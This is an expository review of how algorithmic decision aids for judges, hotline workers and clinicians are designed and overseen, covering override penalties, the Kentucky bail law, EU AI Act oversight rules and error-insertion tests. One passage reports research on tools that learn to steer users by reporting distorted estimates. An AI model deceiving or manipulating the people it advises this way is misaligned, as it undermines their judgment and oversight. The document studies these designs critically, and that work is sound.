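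Withholding a recommendation helps here because the tool's prediction is uncertain and the judge learns something useful at the hearing. If the tool estimated a defendant's risk at 70%, the judge would probably detain him with or without a penalty, and withholding the recommendation could leave her unaware of his risk. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if a tool can return "don't know", and the judge faces no penalty in those cases, the designer can always find a rule that does at least as well as both the tool alone and the judge alone. If the tool shows only risk scores, judges may read a high score as advice to detain, so hiding mid-range scores can help in the same way. Without a penalty, hiding scores could only make the judge's decisions worse.

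A tool that must always make a recommendation should less often give the one that carries the larger penalty for rejecting it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small penalties, assuming among other things that the decision-maker's private information is unrelated to the tool's once the facts they share are known. The best recommendation may also differ from the decision the tool should make by itself. In one of their examples, the tool should switch recommendations at the midpoint of its own signal, however bad each error is. This gives the judge as much information as a two-way recommendation can, and she can then take into account how bad each error is.

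When the judge and the designer weigh errors differently, a penalty for going against the tool's advice can improve decisions. Suppose the judge gives a needless detention a weight of 0.2, while the designer gives it 0.3. She will detain defendants whose risk is above 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. If the tool recommends release and the penalty raises the weight she gives a needless detention by 50%, that weight becomes 0.3 and her threshold rises to the designer's 23.1%.

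### When to remove the tool or the human

An agency that disagrees with its staff could also take some decisions away from them. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an agency that designs a tool, sees its prediction, and then either makes the decision itself or leaves it to a worker with private information. Xu's example is a hotline worker who investigates too little because investigations are a burden to him.

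Suppose the agency wants to investigate every report with a risk above 10%, but the worker investigates only those above 20%. They disagree about any report between the two thresholds. Xu proves that leaving the decision to the worker is strictly better only if the agency would make the same decision as the worker if it knew what he knows. If a phone call will move the estimate for a report to either 5% or 30%, the agency should let the worker decide, because it would agree with him either way. If the call will move the estimate only to 12% or 16%, he will close the report whatever he hears, and the agency would do better to investigate without asking him. In Xu's model, letting the worker decide is strictly better only if his information can move the estimate by more than the gap between the thresholds, which is 10 points here.

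The agency may also do better by removing the tool. Suppose that in 1,000 reports, the worker finds the caller worrying in 400 and reassuring in 600, with average risks of 30% and 5%. Without a score, he investigates the 400, as the agency would want. A score then divides the worrying reports into 200 at 15% and 200 at 45%, and the reassuring ones into 300 at 2% and 300 at 8%. The worker now closes the 200 reports at 15%, which the agency would have investigated. The table counts each missed case of harm as 9 and each needless investigation as 1.

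| Who decides | Reports investigated | Harm missed | Needless investigations | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker without the score | 400 | 30 | 280 | 550 |
| Worker with the score | 200 | 60 | 110 | 650 |
| Score without the worker | 500 | 36 | 386 | 710 |

When a worker and an agency want different things, an accurate score that the worker understands helps him pursue his own goals rather than the agency's. Xu shows that an agency can therefore be worse off if it insists on the most accurate tool or always keeps a human in the loop. The best tool may give as much information as possible about one outcome and deliberately less about the other. Delegation can also become less valuable to the agency when the worker is better informed, but never when his preferences are closer to the agency's.

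These results are hard to apply because the agency has to know the worker's threshold and how useful his private information is. Xu states this assumption and leaves estimating workers' biases to future research. The agency could not infer either one from the override rate alone, because a worker who closes many high-scoring reports may have a high threshold or good information. An agency may also have less control than it has in the model. Xu describes high-scoring reports in Allegheny County as automatically screened in, but supervisors there could close them and often did.

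### Algorithms that learn to steer their users

A designer could leave the decision to a person but build a tool that learns how that person responds to its output and adjusts the output to get the decision the designer wants. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out when this is possible. In one of their examples, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities of repayment. If the tool reports its true estimate of 0.80, he acts as if it were 0.67. The tool therefore reports 0.94, and he acts as if the probability were 0.80.

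Another example is a judge who is more lenient with women. On a scale where higher numbers are more favourable, the tool is designed to produce a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman with equally strong cases. To offset the judge's bias, it reports 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, a tool could learn how a person responds from past cases in which it had not distorted its reports.

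If the judge realises what the tool is doing, she will stop taking its numbers at face value. Xu and Dean find that the tool can then communicate only a range that contains its ideal decision. This is a milder version of the information loss that Cowgill and Stevenson describe.

Xu and Dean assume that the tool can identify the ideal decision and that the judge has no private information, which makes steering look much safer than it would be in screening. Suppose a hotline worker often investigates low-scoring reports because callers tell her about dangers not recorded in the database. A steering tool could treat this as excessive caution and lower the scores it shows her even further to offset it. She would still be officially responsible for the decision, but the tool would have removed her main contribution to it.

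How long steering lasts depends partly on how quickly people discover it. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model an online platform that learns which products look better than they are. In their model, AI benefits consumers if the misleading appearance wears off quickly, but not if it lasts. Their setting is shopping, but judges could also be slow to discover some kinds of steering. If a tool steers a judge towards release, she will eventually hear about some of the resulting crimes, but if it steers her towards detention, she will never find out which defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

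### Kentucky as a test

Albright studied a setting in which recommendations changed but predictions did not. From March 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky used a fixed formula to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could tell judges the rating. That June, a law took effect that recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the formula. If recommendations only convey information, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already get the ratings. If recommendations make lenient mistakes less serious for judges, they should have set money bail less often, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

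Judges did set money bail less often. In about 131,000 cases up to June 2013, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to pay, initially 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Some of this increase could have come from the information in the risk ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they had not, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the high-risk cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

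Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could easily see without a rating that these defendants were low-risk, but the share who did not have to pay still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

The reason for the effect is less certain. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the earlier example, if a third of the blame for a wrongful release moved to the legislature, the judge's loss from that error would fall from 1 to 0.67 and her threshold would rise from 23.1% to 31.0%. A 50% penalty for needless detention against advice produces the same threshold, so researchers cannot tell from bail decisions alone which of the two happened. Judges also had to give a reason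 for an override, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some may have followed the recommendation because it was in the law. Comparing judges who were about to face an election with those who were not could help test the blame explanation.

The comparison has other limits. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. For some offences, it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, and Albright excluded those offences. The study also measured bail decisions rather than later misconduct, so it cannot show whether the new decisions were better.

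The legislature clearly wanted more leniency than the judges did. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were doing, the law would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 rather than below 14. Albright calls a recommendation like the law's a form of algorithmic social engineering. However, the legislature kept its policy separate from the prediction, as Cowgill and Stevenson advise, and did not shade the scores, so judges lost no information. Even so, judges often rejected the recommendation, and the overall release rate rose only briefly.

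In an earlier version of the paper, Albright traced the racial gap in who benefited from the recommendation mainly to differences between judges, since those who handled more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright suggests that these judges felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. If so, a designer cannot assume that the same recommendation changes the consequences of an error equally for every decision-maker.

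### What the models assume about decision-makers

Most of these models assume that people interpret their own information correctly. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done so, but private information misled the weaker ones. A penalty for overriding the tool could improve these judges' decisions even if they and the designer agreed completely about how bad each kind of error is. The models also usually assume that people understand how the tool produces its advice, but many hotline workers and judges did not.

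In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) make weaker assumptions about how people respond to advice. They list four possible responses. A person may ignore the advice, comply with it, defy it by always doing the opposite, or make one decision when the tool recommends nothing and the other whenever it recommends anything. The paper then assumes that the last two don't occur, so advice can move people only towards the recommended action. The authors acknowledge that adversarial incentives could make defiance rational, for example if managers wanted to discredit a tool. But the court staff and caseworkers who resisted tools seldom defied them in this way. More often they ignored the tool or changed its inputs.

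None of these models allows people to change the inputs. Suppose an official who faces the 50% penalty thinks a defendant has a 20% risk, and the tool recommends detention. In the model, she will detain him because release has an expected loss of 0.30 and detention only 0.24. But if she can change an answer about his employment and get a recommendation to release him, the penalty no longer applies and the expected loss from release falls to 0.20. She will release him, as she would have done without the penalty, and the file will contain a false answer and no override. If an agency increases the penalty for overrides, its override rate may therefore fall because staff are changing the inputs instead.

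## Designs for human review and the tests of them

A penalty for overriding a tool pushes staff to follow it. The European Union's AI Act tries to protect their freedom to reject its output. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

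These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and migration. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool indefinitely without meeting Article 14, while a labour office with a similar tool would have until 2030.

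Staff who know about automation bias may still fail to resist it, which matters for how regulators check compliance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments. A checklist might ask whether staff have heard about their tendency to overtrust AI and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, staff would monitor the system while an auditor counted how many of its errors they caught. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results, but an office that passed every item would then not be tested, even if its staff caught few errors.

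### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required. The evidence suggests that people cannot, because they often accept wrong advice and override correct advice. Green also objected that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can cite the human reviewer as a safeguard when it adopts a tool, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the tool does harm.

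Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the tool. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection regulators, accepts part of this argument. Its resolution on human oversight says that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

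Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators in some studies did catch a system's errors. They propose four conditions for effective oversight. A hotline supervisor would meet them if she could change the decision (causal power), knew enough about the case and the tool (epistemic access), was alert and free to act (self-control), and wanted to protect the child rather than herself (fitting intentions).

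The conditions help explain some failures. Polish counsellors could change a profile but had too little time to judge it, and many Allegheny County screeners did not know what their tool counted. But the second condition partly restates the problem, because often the only way an agency can find out whether a supervisor knows enough is to check whether she catches errors. Green could accept all four conditions and still say that agencies rarely meet them.

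Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A score that looks certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice. This is plausible, but colleagues can also mislead one another, as some Colorado teams may have done when they discounted high scores after discussing them.

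*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Mishra and colleagues cite, provides the broadest evidence, an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do better than both people and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. An agency that cannot legally automate a decision may care more about the comparison with people alone, since it can only choose between staff with the tool and staff without it.

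### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Agencies can also use the two-step method for measuring reliance as a safeguard. The reviewer records a decision first so that the advice doesn't anchor her judgment before she has examined the case. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice, some of it wrong, on replacing ingredients in meals. People over-relied on the advice less when the design made them think before relying on it than when it showed them the advice and an explanation straight away. Some over-reliance remained, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

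*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the advice was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

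Half of the participants saw the advice before classifying the sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who classified the sound first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in one block could be due to chance, but there is no sign that classifying the sound first helped.

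All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI. Participants who had formed a view first therefore agreed with 48% of this advice. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, even with the mismatched pictures, so many of them must have given the right answer and then switched to the AI's.

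Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Confidence in their initial answers fell among those who classified the sounds first, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants may have doubted themselves rather than a system advertised as 96% accurate.

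This qualifies what Vaccaro and colleagues found, because being more accurate than the AI was not enough for participants to benefit from its advice. In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI on their own, but they did worse with its advice than without it because they did not know they were more accurate. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants did worse than it, so complementarity did not occur in any block.

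The experiment was unusually severe because the system was wrong ten times in a row, which is rare, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Specialists with access to the patient might have trusted their own judgment more. In Pesapane's experiment, however, breast radiologists who had already given a correct rating changed it in about a third of the cases with altered advice.

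People who form a view first may also give the score too little weight. Teams in Douglas County saw the score after reaching an assessment and nearly always kept their decision, even when the score might have been a useful warning. Perhaps forming a view first protects people only if they are confident in it, but very confident people may ignore good advice. Nobody has tested this directly across these settings. Schlicker and colleagues note that independent assessments might also preserve diagnostic skills, though they take extra time.

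### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that a recommendation depends on something irrelevant. For example, if a tool shows that a custody dispute produced a high score, a hotline worker can check whether the dispute matters. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Heatmaps seemed to help in Pesapane's study, although the session with heatmaps always came last.

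People may also use an explanation to answer a question it does not address. For *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation that was introducing a tool to help prevent falls among older adults. The tool showed which factors contributed most to its predictions. People at the organisation tried to use these factors to decide which services to offer, but found that services could not change many of them. For example, a long record of hospital visits may predict a fall without causing it, and a service cannot change that record.

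Hotline staff could make a similar mistake, because an explanation such as "twelve earlier reports" may be correct about why a score is high without showing that the child is in danger now.

### Showing uncertainty

A tool can show a confidence score with each recommendation, so that reviewers check the doubtful cases more carefully. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from confidence scores, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. The scores also have to be accurate. If a tool is wrong in 30% of the cases it marks as 95% certain, reviewers who rely on the scores will check many of its errors less carefully.

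A more structured design uses prediction sets. Instead of one answer, the tool gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the system decides automatically when the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses from the set when it contains several. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could give any answer.

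Suppose a tool rates mammograms and, for one image, limits a radiologist to categories 2 and 4. She only has to decide whether the finding is harmless or suspicious, which may be easier than choosing among all the categories. But if the right category is missing from the options for 5% of images, she will get all of those images wrong, so the restriction helps only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

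For a decision with two options, such as whether to investigate a report, a set with both options shows the worker only that the prediction is uncertain. Developers also need past cases with known outcomes to choose the size of the sets, and the selective labels problem makes such cases hard to find.

### Withholding advice and routing cases

A tool can also withhold advice in some cases and leave the person to decide alone. The theory of withholding suggests that this helps when advice would stop people from using what they know. Noti and Chen (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their system used data on people's decisions to predict when advice would help them, and gave advice only then. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with fixed rules for giving advice, and responded more positively to the advice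 they received.

The result supports selective advice, but an agency would need to know where its staff go wrong before it could train such a system, and courts and hotlines often don't know this. The system would also need retraining if staff changed how they responded to advice, and staff who knew the rule might treat the absence of advice as a recommendation.

Routing is more drastic because people never see some cases, which leaves them more time for the others. In the German mammography study, the researchers estimated that detection would still have risen if nobody had read the examinations that AI tagged as normal. But routing works only if the system sends people the cases it is likely to get wrong. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions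 handle personal data, considers it a myth that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, since most can't accurately detect their own limits.

Input quality can also vary without the system detecting it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators performed ultrasound scans on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations (69.8% were correct before seeing it and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few to establish the AI's general performance, but the range shows why the review recommends checking image quality and having the system decline unsuitable images.

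An agency that lets a system handle some cases alone should have people review a random sample of them, because otherwise it can't estimate how many the system gets wrong. Suppose a system closes 8,000 reports a year and staff reread 400 of them. If they find four that needed an investigation, the estimate for the whole year is 80, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 200.

### Requiring reasons or a second person

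Agencies often make staff justify an override or get approval for it. In Allegheny County, only a supervisor could close a report marked as a mandatory screen-in. Such rules can stop careless overrides, but they also encourage staff to accept advice they think is wrong. The evidence comes mostly from agencies that applied a rule to everyone, so it doesn't show how the same staff would have decided without the rule. A simple randomised comparison could require staff to give a reason only for overrides in half of the cases and for every decision in the other half.

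The second arrangement would remove the unequal effort that worries critics of the Home Office tool. It would also take longer, and busy staff might paste the same sentence into every form. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of acceptances would take less time and still let managers see whether staff had opened the file.

Under Article 14, if a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, matches a person to a record, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes accepting the output harder than rejecting it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

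A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both defer to the system in the same cases, both will accept close to 20%. Letting the second reviewer see the first one's answer would probably raise the share that both accept.

### Measuring effects over repeated exposure

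A design that works in the first week may fail after six months, when staff have learned to trust the tool or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose an agency compares similar workers in week 20:

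| Worker's history | Correct decisions in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 70% |
| Gets the tool for the first time in week 20 | 78% |
| Has had the tool since week 1 | 74% |
| Had the tool until week 20, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with workers who have never had the tool, and is a gain of eight percentage points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of four. Together they make the global effect, the difference between always and never having the tool:

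global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 4 = 4 points.

The skilling effect is the difference between workers who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. Here, the workers who lost it do four points worse, which suggests that the tool has weakened their own judgment. If a trial reported only the global effect, readers would see a modest gain but not the fading benefit or the loss of skill.

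Many trials, including the Dane County trial, randomly choose the cases in which a worker sees advice. Workers therefore have experience with the tool even when they decide cases without advice. If, in the example, partial exposure changed workers as much as constant exposure, the trial would measure a gain of eight points (74% versus 66%), twice the true global effect. An analysis of the Dane County data found no evidence of such carry-over, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

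In their alternative, the "stepped double wedge", researchers randomly assign workers to always have the tool, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. This lets researchers measure all four effects, but the estimates can be less precise than those from a simpler trial, so a court with five judges could learn little from it. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that one worker's exposure doesn't affect another's decisions. The second assumption would be doubtful in an office where colleagues discuss cases. So far, Wang and Baiocchi have compared the designs mathematically and in simulations.

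### Measuring appropriate reliance in a working agency

An agency can start by keeping better records. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A hotline could do this for a random tenth of its reports to limit the extra work. It would need to log the direction and reason for every override, and later add what happened to the child.

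Suppose workers send investigators to 120 families against the tool's advice. They choose a reason from a short list, and the agency later compares the results:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Investigators found harm |
|---|---|---|
| The caller described a danger that the tool does not count | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| The score seemed too low for this family | 60 | 3 (5%) |

If the agency thinks an investigation is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, the first group of overrides was useful and the second mostly was not. For reports that workers closed against the tool's advice, the agency would have to follow the children through hospital records, as the Colorado trial did, or investigate a random sample.

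The organisation also has to act on what it finds. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where an automated decision could seriously affect people's rights. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, appeals, analysis of the causes of failures, and whether operators have the authority to override or suspend the system. These are useful, but they do not show how many errors the operators catch.

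Inserting known errors directly measures how often staff catch them. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and notifies the screener afterwards. If staff catch 40 of 50 inserted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. With so few errors, the agency could not tell whether staff miss one in three or one in nine. If they caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

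The agency must also count how often staff reject correct advice, since someone who rejects everything will catch all 50 errors. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including dangerous cases that the tool scores as safe, because readers in the British mammography experiment coped much better with false alarms than with missed cancers. They should also be rare, or staff will become unusually suspicious. If one recommendation in 200 contains a planted error, 50 errors require 10,000 cases. Fifty errors are enough for a rough estimate of the office's catch rate, but with 25 workers, each would see only two, which is far too few to rank individuals.

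Staff who are good at catching single errors may still miss a gradual decline, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect one because they can compare results across many patients.

### Limits on planting errors in live cases

An agency should not let a false recommendation affect a real person. A planted low score that nobody catches could leave a child with someone who is hurting her, and a planted recommendation to detain could put a defendant in jail. An average benefit to future cases does not justify imposing these risks on someone who has not agreed to them. The participants in the heart-sound experiment consented and learned about the manipulation afterwards, and their mistakes could not harm a patient because the recordings were old.

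The safest test uses closed or invented cases that look like ordinary work, with identifying details removed. The software should reveal the error as soon as the worker decides, and should keep the case out of real files so that another official or a future model doesn't treat it as genuine. Test cases still take time from real ones, so an overloaded hotline should not run them during its busiest hours.

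Planting an error in a live case is risky even if it is corrected before anyone acts on it. The worker may remember the false score and judge the family differently after the correction, and a technical fault could prevent the correction. For detention, child protection or urgent medical decisions, these risks are a strong reason to use only test cases.

Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the results to punish staff, staff have a reason to share the answers or to reject more recommendations to protect themselves, and the catch rate will no longer measure their ordinary work.
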